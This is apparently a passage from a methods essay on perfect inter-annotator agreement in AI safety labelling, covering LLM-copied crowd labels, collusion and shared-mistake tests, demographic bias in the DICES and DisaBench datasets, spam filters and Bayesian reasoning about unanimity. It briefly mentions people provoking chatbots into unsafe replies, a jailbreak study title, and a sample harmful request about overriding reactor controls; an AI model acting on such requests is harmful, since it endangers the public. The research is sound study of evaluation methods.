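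Researchers notice the problem less often than these rates would suggest. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from a model. Fourteen of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were unusually similar, which would inflate agreement. Six had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment.

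None of these studies measured labelling. A model saves a lot of effort in writing a summary but much less in choosing between "harmful" and "safe", although reading a long response also takes time. Model use may be harder to detect in labels, however, because a summary's style can reveal its source, while the label "harmful" looks the same whoever chose it. The rate for safety labels therefore can't be inferred from the rate for summaries. Figures for crowd workers also don't apply to authors or hired experts, who produced many of the perfect scores.

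Even heavy use of models by workers would not normally produce perfect agreement. If 40% of workers used a model, both workers would have used one in only 16% of randomly matched pairs. The models' labels would also have to match, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that rewording the prompt is enough to change some of a judge's labels.

### The trouble with a fixed cutoff

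Survey researchers argued in 2016 about a rule that treats agreement above some level as a sign of copying, and the same argument applies to labels.

Kuriakose and Robbins proposed the rule in *Don't Get Duped*. They worried that survey firms were duplicating real interviews and changing a few answers to hide it. For each respondent, they found the other respondent with the most similar answers and calculated the share of questions on which the two matched. If more than 5% of a survey's respondents matched someone else on over 85% of the questions, they considered falsification likely. Nearly one in five of the more than 1,000 international datasets they examined looked suspicious by this test.

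They had chosen the 85% cutoff partly because simulated honest surveys never exceeded it. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016), Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, objected that those simulations were unrealistic because they used 100 yes-or-no questions and made respondents equally likely to give either answer. On many real survey questions, most people give the same answer. The Pew researchers simulated surveys of 1,000 honest respondents in which the popularity of answers varied. In the typical survey, 15% of respondents exceeded the cutoff when there were 60 questions, and 91% did when there were 20.

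The same thing happened with real data. In four American telephone surveys that Pew had no reason to doubt, between 12% and 39% of respondents exceeded the cutoff. In a survey on religion, 39% of Mormons exceeded it but only 1% of Jews did, because Mormons' answers were much more alike. Simmons and colleagues concluded that honest data can produce any match rate, depending on the number of questions, answer options and respondents, and on how similar the respondents are.

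Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% "is not a magic number" and that the test only flags surveys for investigation. The test had led one project to discover that it had published the wrong data file, and the Arab Barometer, which Robbins directs, to find some fabricated interviews in one country. The match rate could not establish what had happened in a flagged survey.

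Agreement between annotators has the same weakness. Raw agreement rises when one label dominates, so an 85% cutoff would flag almost any honest pair who label a very safe model's outputs. It would also flag the group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment that had detailed guidelines (93.7%) and pass the groups that did not. On a task where honest agreement is 77.5%, someone who copied a fifth of the labels would reach only 82% and would not be flagged. A cutoff on κ corrects for the skew but not for clear rules or easy items. A κ of 1.0 is a reason to ask how the team collected the labels, but it may have an innocent explanation.

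### Removing the agreement that honest work would produce

A better test removes the agreement expected from honest people and looks at what is left. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) did this for product ratings. The collusion was "non-adversarial" because the raters wanted to avoid work, not to promote or damage a product. One member of a group rated the products and the others copied the ratings with small changes. On one product, for example, three members of a group gave scores of 3, 3 and 6 out of 10.

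The data came from 123 people who rated up to 20 products, including 36 who later admitted colluding in about six groups. The method subtracts each product's average rating so that two people don't look alike just because both liked a popular product. It then compares the remaining differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones, and flags any pair of people who score above 0.85.

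The method classified 93.5% of the raters correctly. The published rates are consistent with it having flagged 42 people, six of whom had not admitted to colluding, though some of the six may have done so. Copying moved the average rating by more than 5% for at least half of the products and by up to 18% for one. Treating each detected group as a single rater removed most of that distortion.

These colluders would not have produced a perfect score, because they changed some answers to avoid detection. People who copy labels exactly either are not trying to hide it or do not think they are doing anything wrong.

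The method suits opinions better than safety labels. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that on tasks with correct answers it may flag people for being right. But ignoring copying on such tasks is also risky. Song, Liu and Zhang point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most algorithms for inferring the true label from many workers' labels assume the workers are independent. If three of five workers share one answer among themselves, a majority vote counts it three times and always adopts it.

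### Testing for a model's labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to workers who take their labels from a model. They do not need to know the right answers. They ask whether a worker's labels contain any information, shared with other workers, that the model's labels lack. The method has four steps:

1. The researcher has a language model label the items, or a sample of them, and sorts the items by the model's label.
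2. For each item that a worker labelled, the researcher picks another worker who labelled it, and gives the first worker a point if the two labels agree.
3. The researcher then picks a second item to which the model gave the same label, and looks up the other worker's label for it. If that matches the first worker's label on the original item, the first worker loses a point.
4. The worker's score is the average of these gains and losses, weighted by how often the model used each label.

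When there are more than two labels, two labels "agree" if they occur together more often than chance would predict among items with the same model label.

Suppose a model labels 100 responses safe, but 20 of them contain a dangerous step that it failed to detect. Honest annotators notice the step in all 20 and label those responses unsafe, while annotators who copy the model label all 100 safe.

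| Pair | Agreement on the same response | Agreement across different responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| One honest, one copier | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 68% is 0.8² + 0.2², the chance that two honest labels match when they belong to unrelated responses. The honest pair and the copying pair each agree perfectly, so κ over the whole dataset might not distinguish them. The score distinguishes them because the honest annotators agree about which responses the model got wrong.

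Zhang and colleagues tested the method on social media comments that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on people's preferences between pairs of model answers. They replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. With the new method, the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheat was 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for plain agreement. However, an older method that does not use the model's labels did almost as well on the three kinds of abusive comment (0.84 to 0.92). The new method had a large advantage only on preferences, at 0.85 compared with 0.70.

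The method works best if the researcher uses the same model as the cheats. Labels from a different model don't account for all the information the cheats share, so the cheats can look more honest than they are. The method also doesn't reliably catch people who do the work and then blend their own labels with the model's.

It is also of little use on easy items. If honest annotators never disagree with the model, they score zero, just as copiers do. A study with two annotators and 100 responses also provides far less data than these tests, which had dozens or hundreds of labels per worker.

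The underlying idea can still help with a single perfect score. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human labels on 5 of 100 compliance judgments, and the two coders agreed with each other on all five. Coders who had copied GPT-5.5's labels would probably have matched it on those five. This is some evidence against copying from GPT-5.5, but it does not rule out another source.

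### Shared mistakes on planted items

Researchers who know some of the right answers can test for dependence more directly by looking for shared mistakes. Two honest annotators should often agree on correct labels because both are reading the same response, but they should seldom make the same mistake unless something about the item misleads them both.

Suppose a team hides 50 responses with known labels among the ordinary ones, and two annotators each mislabel five of them. If all 50 are equally hard and the annotators work separately, the expected number that both mislabel is 0.5 (5 × 5/50). The table compares plausible results for an honest pair with results for a pair in which one person copied everything.

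| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked separately | 41 | 8 | 1 | 84% |
| One copied the other | 45 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

All four people are right 90% of the time, so checking each person's accuracy would not reveal copying. But the chance that two people working independently would make the same five mistakes is 1 in 2.1 million.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty. If only ten of the planted responses are hard, and all the mistakes fall on those ten, the chance is 1 in 252. If a bad rule leads everyone to mislabel the same five, their mistakes will match without coincidence or copying. The team should see how other annotators, who had no chance to copy, label those five. More detailed labels also help, because they allow more ways to be wrong. With four labels there are three wrong choices per item, so two people who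 each picked a wrong label at random on the same five items would match on all five once in 243 times.

The test needs many planted items. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, recommend that at least 5% of an annotator's items have known answers and look like the rest. That minimum is useful for checking attention over a long project, but it gives only five planted items in a sample of 100. An annotator with a 10% error rate would get all five right 59% of the time, leaving no mistakes to compare. Tseng and colleagues also recommend giving annotators the items in different orders so that no two work on the same item at once, which makes sharing answers harder.

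Checking for shared mistakes cannot catch an annotator who copies correct labels. To catch this kind of copying, researchers could show two annotators different versions of a planted response under the same item number, one with a dangerous step and one without. Honest annotators should label the two versions differently, while a copier would give a label that does not fit the version on the screen. The test would probably miss two annotators who each paste their own version into a chatbot.

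## The case that the annotators share a bias

Even a test that caught every copied label would not show that the remaining labels are right. Two annotators who work honestly and separately can make the same mistake because they trained together, have similar backgrounds, or know little about the harm they are judging. If neither knows that a phrase is a coded insult, both will miss it and mark the response safe.

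The annotators may also share a view of harm that many other people reject, without being wrong in any simple sense. Their labels then record what one group considers harmful, though readers will probably take them as labels for harm in general.

### Why the score stays the same

Raw agreement, κ, α and AC1 use only the annotators' labels, so the scores don't depend on whether those labels are correct.

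Suppose 30 of 100 responses are harmful, and ten of those rely on coded insults that none of the three annotators recognises. If the annotators judge everything else correctly, they all mark the same 20 responses harmful, and every agreement coefficient equals 1 even though they missed a third of the harmful responses. They would have produced the same labels and score if the ten phrases had been harmless.

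Hiring more annotators with the same gap in their knowledge won't reveal the problem, because a tenth annotator who doesn't know the phrases will agree with the other nine. A larger sample only makes it more certain that these annotators agree. Researchers need evidence from outside the group, such as labels from people with different knowledge.

### Many raters for each conversation

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected labels of this kind. They drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For each sampled conversation, raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations in the chatbot's last reply.

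| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Every rater in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations, so it is the better set for comparing groups. Of the 104 raters who remained, 57 were women and 47 were men. By race or ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. By age, 49 were in Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older.

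A rater's overall label was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. Just over 60% of the overall labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". This rule inflates disagreement somewhat, because a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these labels to test whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. They calculated Krippendorff's α within each group and a similar coefficient between the group and all other raters, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared outlook. To test whether chance could explain a ratio, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratio.

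| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. The ratio for White men was the only one in the table that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people. These men preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool.

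In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted statistical models to both sets together and also found that combinations of race and gender mattered more than either alone. For example, they estimated that the odds of an "unsafe" rating were 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem.

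Google's trust and safety specialists, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. One specialist labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of those the specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Measuring agreement among the specialists alone could not have shown this difference.

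### What a panel of three would have reported

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item. DICES lets researchers work out what such a panel would have reported if all its members had come from one group.

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters (9 people) and 70% of the 23 Black raters (16 people) chose "unsafe". The table gives the chances for three raters drawn at random from each pool.

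| Panel drawn from | All three say "unsafe" | None says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 White raters | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| 23 Black raters | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| All 104 raters | 19.8% | 6.8% |

A panel of three White raters would agree 28% of the time and a panel of three Black raters 34%, not much more than the 27% for a panel from the whole pool. But when the White raters agree, they are nearly seven times as likely to label the reply not unsafe as unsafe, while the Black raters are 16 times as likely to label it unsafe as not unsafe. A paper based on either panel could report a unanimous label for a conversation that split the full pool.

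The effect on agreement is larger when each group is more united. Suppose that 95% of one group would call an item safe and 95% of another would call it harmful. Three people from the same group would agree on 86% of such items. A panel of three with members from both groups would agree on less than 5%.

No group in DICES came close to perfect agreement. Even among the nine White men, an α of 0.218 with three "safe" labels for every "unsafe" one implies that two of them would agree on only about 71% of conversations. So a common race and gender cannot explain a perfect score on a sample like the one in DICES. Shared background better explains a panel's agreement on a few contested items in an otherwise clear sample, or which way the labels lean.

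### Harm that some people recognise and others don't

Annotators may also share a bias because of what they have or haven't experienced. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harms to people with disabilities, such as telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check an egg. They worked with disabled people and red-teaming specialists to write 175 prompts, gave the prompts to three models, and had people with lived experience of disability label the 525 responses.

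Four annotators first rated how harmful each prompt was, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was respectable (α = 0.632), and they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. If a team labelled every prompt rated 3 or higher as harmful, the strictest annotator would mark most of the prompts harmful and the most lenient would mark fewer than half. A team that happened to recruit four lenient people would get high agreement and label few prompts harmful.

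The responses were harder to label. Two annotators judged each of the 525 as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143 (27.2%). κ averaged 0.31, and fell to 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity, though the pity figure is imprecise because it comes from only 33 responses to 11 prompts. Kim and colleagues argue that the rubric was not to blame, because it produced much better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. That doesn't follow, since the rubric could have been clear about those categories but vague about pity. Still, it is at least plausible that disabled people differ over which kinds of sympathy are demeaning.

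A fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability, settled the disputes, calling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. According to Kim and colleagues, this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. Two people like the fifth might have agreed more often because both missed subtle harms that the others noticed.

Automatic classifiers show more clearly how agreement can come from missing the same things. The two that Kim and colleagues ran on the responses flagged only 1% and 2% of those the annotators had labelled harmful. The classifiers must therefore have agreed with each other on at least 97% of the harmful responses, nearly always by missing the harm.

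Images raise similar problems. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Each pair received at least 20 ratings. Overall reliability was 0.24, although the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed.

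*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same ratings, in which raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Black raters gave an average score of 1.09 for their own reactions, and White raters gave 0.70. The averages for other people's reactions were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. An all-White panel would therefore have understated the harm that Black raters reported, especially if the rubric had asked only about the raters' own reactions.

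The raters also left 5,372 comments, many of which gave reasons that the labels didn't cover. Some raters found an image disturbing because the model had drawn a face badly. Others judged the prompt too, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. Nudity sometimes distracted raters from a stereotype. Two raters who both call an image harmful because of a distorted face agree, but their labels measure the quality of the drawing.

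### Ratings that depend on wording

The argument so far has assumed that annotators hold a view of harm and report it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey research has long found that people answer questions even when they have no settled opinion, forming a judgment on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators do the same when they rate unfamiliar or value-laden material.

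Part of their evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with nearly the same meaning and judged three pairs to be equivalent. They then compared the two ratings that each person had given, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Difference between the two ratings | Share of 281 comparisons |
|---|---|
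| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16–30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two as equally dangerous, although a reader might take the second for an engineering question. Three pairs are also little evidence for a general claim.

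The agreement score is misleading when all the annotators react to wording in the same way, because only differences between annotators lower it. Suppose a sample contains 50 pairs of equivalent requests, with one alarming and one bland version in each pair. If every annotator marks the alarming version harmful and the bland one safe, κ is 1.0, even though every annotator has given opposite labels to requests with the same meaning in all 50 pairs.

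The PluriHarms evidence doesn't show that this happens. It shows that individual annotators are inconsistent, which by itself would tend to lower agreement. But the less consistent half did lean in a common direction, rating prompts about 13 points lower on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a dataset's labels can depend a good deal on which annotators the team keeps.

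### How recruitment produces agreement

Teams often choose annotators partly by whether their labels agree with someone else's. Experts could take part in OASIS, for instance, only if they agreed sufficiently with the lead annotators. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who haven't understood the task, but it also excludes people who understand it and see harm differently.

Suppose 100 people apply to label responses, and 70 of them consider jokes about a certain group harmless while 30 consider them harmful. The qualification test has ten items, three of them jokes of this kind with "safe" as the expected answer, and applicants need eight correct answers to pass. The 30 who consider the jokes harmful fail even if they get the other seven items right. Two randomly chosen applicants would have agreed on such jokes 58% of the time, but two who passed always agree. A κ calculated from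 the labels of those who passed doesn't reflect the views of the 30 who failed.

Filtering out spam (careless or dishonest work) after labelling can have the same effect. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common spam filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. The datasets were DICES-350, with 19 spammers among 123 raters, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs, with 40 spammers among 207 respondents.

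The simplest filter scored each annotator by their average κ with everyone else. CrowdTruth also measures how closely an annotator's labels match other people's, but it gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. MACE is a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator gives the true label instead of spamming. Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring annotators a few at a time. At each step, they checked how well the filter had separated spammers from honest annotators and how much the remaining labels differed from those of all the honest annotators.

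On DICES, κ and MACE did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%, at most five people. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in. As the filters removed more people, they increasingly discarded honest annotators with unusual opinions, and the average labels moved further from the honest average. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators by these methods.

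The filters performed poorly because they were suited to spammers who answer at random. When the researchers added artificial spammers of this kind, all three filters caught them fairly well. But most real spammers had labels that looked like anyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks "safe" in a mostly safe dataset agrees with the majority most of the time, so a filter based on agreement can keep that person and remove a careful annotator who notices harms that others miss.

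The results on DICES may overstate how well the filters work. Homan and colleagues say that an unusually high rate of disagreement was one of the signs that led them to inspect a rater's work by hand, along with repeated answers and odd timing. If some of the 19 "spammers" were dissenters, the results counted removing them as a success.

### One policy for everyone

People who want to enforce a single policy can reply that none of this is a defect, because prescriptive labelling requires annotators to apply the rule even when they disagree with it. On this view, the dissenters who failed the qualification test were unsuitable for the job, and the gap between experts and crowd in DICES would mainly show that untrained people apply a safety policy badly.

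Some of the disagreement in DICES may be error. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had a language model record which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they found simple rules, made of combinations of these features, that predicted an "unsafe" label. They then compared these rules with the ones that predicted the experts' labels.

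Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Other raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the instructions didn't make this clear, and Oesterling and colleagues treat these cases as gaps in the policy.

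A rater who marks a pleasant reply to a racist remark as unsafe may have mistakenly judged the remark instead of the reply, or may think that replying pleasantly is itself harmful. Both kinds of rater would often give the same labels, and a simple rule fitted to 350 labels may not distinguish between them.

The reply is convincing when a paper claims only that responses break a stated policy, since the opinions of people outside the project then matter little. It is much less convincing when the paper claims that the responses are harmful, because the policy may omit a harm. The reply also doesn't cover cases the policy doesn't address, where annotators have to use their own judgment and may agree perfectly because the team recruited people who think alike.

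### Error or viewpoint?

Researchers can decide whether a dissenting label is a mistake or a different view of harm by asking the same annotator again. They can repeat some items unannounced among later ones, or clarify the task, and see whether the label changes.

| Source of the dissenting label | Same item again, later | After a clearer explanation of the task |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | usually changes | usually changes |
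| A misread task | stays | changes |
| A different view of harm | stays | stays |

The second column alone is not enough, because someone who always judges the user's message instead of the reply will be perfectly consistent. The explanation also has to be about the task ("judge only the reply") and not the answer ("changing the subject is safe"), because people can follow a rule they disagree with.

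Some labels fail even the simplest form of this test. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in another dataset who rated the same exchange three times, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user says hello and a chatbot offers to help. Whatever caused these ratings, they don't reflect a stable view.

Differences between groups are further evidence that annotators disagree because of their views, since random slips would not follow race, education or experience. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education and experience of toxic content helped to explain who disagreed about which prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in the same data. If disagreement were mostly carelessness, we would expect traits to predict both disagreement and inconsistency, or neither. However, a group can also share a misunderstanding, for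 instance if its members understand a word in the instructions differently from other annotators. People within a group can also disagree because they hold different views.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed example of disagreement that appears to reflect different viewpoints. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 language model responses to researcher-written messages about mental health problems. Their reliability was only 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect professional standards to be clearest.

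Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect incompatible clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The consistent differences in strictness support this conclusion, but the interviews are weaker evidence, since people often explain their decisions with reasons that did not produce them. Each philosophy was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so the study cannot separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person.

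If Jafari and colleagues are right, a team that had hired three safety-first psychiatrists would have found much better agreement on the same responses, and would have had no dissenting labels to investigate. Such a team could ask five people recruited in a different way to label some of the same items. If each of the five disagrees with the panel on different items, they are probably making slips. If all five disagree with it on the same ten, the members of each group share something that sets them apart from the other group, and the team would still have to work out which group, if either, was mistaken.

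## How to tell the explanations apart

How surprising a perfect score is depends mainly on how often honest, careful annotators working separately would agree on the same items. If they would agree on almost every item, the score needs no special explanation. If they would differ on one item in twenty, 100 matches in a row would be very unlikely, and it makes sense to look for leaked answers or copied labels.

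Published agreement scores vary too much to show which explanation is right for any particular study. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a dataset used to train models to be helpful and harmless, annotators sorted 400 items a second time as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. κ between the two sets of labels was only 0.50, which implies that they matched on about 70% of items. Annotators marked nearly the same number of items harmful both times (162 and 170), so similar totals don't show that annotators agree about individual items.

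At the other extreme, in *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three authors reached a κ of 0.91 to 0.95 between pairs, using a version of κ that gives small disagreements less weight. They had discussed the labels and chosen examples before they started. Many of their remaining disagreements came from overlooking a short warning in a long response. Good rules don't prevent such slips, so even well-trained annotators are likely to fall a little short of perfect agreement on long responses.

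### When unanimity weakens a conclusion

A small chance of a hidden failure can make unanimous evidence less convincing than slightly mixed evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a police identity parade, in which each witness tries to pick out the culprit from a group that includes the suspect.

Gunn and colleagues take their accuracy figures from an experiment with staged crimes. Witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was in the line-up. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked someone, which gives an innocent suspect in a line-up of six a 13.3% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, they assume each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

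Let g be the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect in a fair parade, f the chance for an innocent one, b the chance in a biased parade, and c the chance that the parade is biased. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt after n witnesses have all picked the suspect:

P(guilty) = [(1 − c)gⁿ + cbⁿ] / [(1 − c)gⁿ + (1 − c)fⁿ + 2cbⁿ]

| Unanimous witnesses | No chance of bias | 1% chance of bias |
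|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 58.5% |

If there is a 1% chance that the parade is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses at a fair parade would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, but at a biased parade they would all pick the suspect 35% of the time. Ten unanimous identifications therefore raise the probability that the parade was biased from 1% to 83%, and identifications at a biased parade are not evidence of guilt. If only nine of the ten had picked the suspect, the probability of guilt would be higher, at about 82%.

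The same thing could happen when ten annotators all call a borderline response harmful, if the screen might have revealed the label. But the effect disappears if honest witnesses recognise a guilty suspect at least as often as witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect, guilty or not. If g were 95% instead of 52%, ten unanimous witnesses would make guilt 99.4% likely. Honest annotators agree about that often on easy items, so unanimity on those items is no reason for doubt.

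The effect also disappears if there is no chance of a hidden failure. If witnesses at a biased identity parade can still sometimes tell guilt from innocence, Gunn and colleagues' analysis implies that confidence falls and then rises again as more witnesses agree.

### Were the labels independent?

Perfect agreement on 100 items raises the question of whether the two annotators labelled independently. This is a separate question from whether their labels are right.

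Suppose that, before seeing the score, a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the labels came from a dependent process that always gives full agreement, such as entering one agreed label under both names. Let a be the chance that two honest annotators agree on an item. After n matches on n items, the probability of a dependent process is

P(dependent) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95aⁿ).

The table gives the result for 100 items, with two other starting probabilities for comparison.

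| Honest agreement per item | Chance of 100 honest matches | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 63% | 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 37% | 2.7% | 13% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 22% |

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often safety labels come from a dependent process. For any of the three starting points, the probability of a dependent process after a perfect score depends heavily on how hard the items are. Starting at 5%, the same perfect score makes a dependent process very likely if honest annotators would agree on 95% of items, but barely changes that probability if they would agree on 99.9%.

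The calculation works only for complete agreement. Simmons and colleagues illustrate this with two survey respondents who have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions. The two will match on all 100 less than 1% of the time, but on at least 85 more than 99% of the time. So 100 matches may be surprising even when 90 would not be.

Using an average for a also makes perfect agreement among honest annotators look a little too likely if some items are much harder than others. Suppose honest annotators are certain to agree on 98 items and have an even chance of agreeing on each of the other two. Their average agreement is 99%, which would imply a 37% chance of 100 matches, but the actual chance is 25%.

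Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply similar reasoning to panels of AI models. If 20 independent models are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. They call a shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence only after adjusting for easy questions and for differences in the models' accuracy.

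Independent labels can still share a bias that no agreement score reveals. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that judge items through a shared representation. Their verdicts form the same pattern whether or not that representation tracks the truth.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The entries describe tendencies, and more than one explanation can apply to the same study.

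| Check | Clear rules | Easy items | Leaked answers | Copied labels | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by difficulty and class | high on hard items too | few hard items, or lower agreement on them | high throughout | high throughout | high throughout |
| Timestamps and edit logs | longer responses take longer | the same, but faster | too little time to read | bursts of labels, or edits towards the other annotator | nothing unusual |
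| Hidden repeats | same label | same label | label changes if the cue changes | both annotators change together | same label |
| Planted items with known labels | few mistakes | mistakes on hard items, partly shared | shared mistakes where the cue misleads | nearly all mistakes shared | shared mistakes on one kind of harm |
| Deliberately wrong suggestions | rejected | rejected | often accepted | both give the same label, whatever each one saw | rejected unless they fit the bias |
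| Blind relabelling by outsiders | match if they have the rubric | match even without it | differ on hard items | differ on hard items | match if their background is similar |
| Rubric without surface cues | labels stay much the same | labels stay the same | agreement falls | agreement stays high if copying continues | labels stay much the same |
| Panel from other groups | match | match | differ on hard items | differ on hard items | differ on one kind of harm |

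No single row separates all five explanations. The first row mainly identifies easy items, for example, and cannot distinguish good rules from copying.

### Checks on data the team already has

The simplest check is to calculate agreement separately for harmful and safe responses, for each model, and for easy and hard items. Researchers need another way to identify the hard items, because perfect agreement leaves no disagreements between annotators to go by. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took two trained models that performed about equally well and chose prompts where an LLM judge had rated their responses differently. On these items, the researchers' own labels matched the judge's 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe and 79% on whether it refused a benign request. The same method could supply hard items for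 a test of agreement between people.

Separate figures for each model matter because some models give clearer responses than others. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated harm on a five-point scale. They agreed closely on responses from GPT-4o and Qwen Omni, but their ratings varied more for GPT-5 and several versions of Claude Sonnet. A sample drawn mostly from the first two models would have made the same annotators look more reliable.

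The hard group also has to be large enough that honest annotators are unlikely to agree on every item. If they agree on 80% of hard items, they will agree on all ten items in a group of ten about 11% of the time. With 14 items, the chance falls below 5%.

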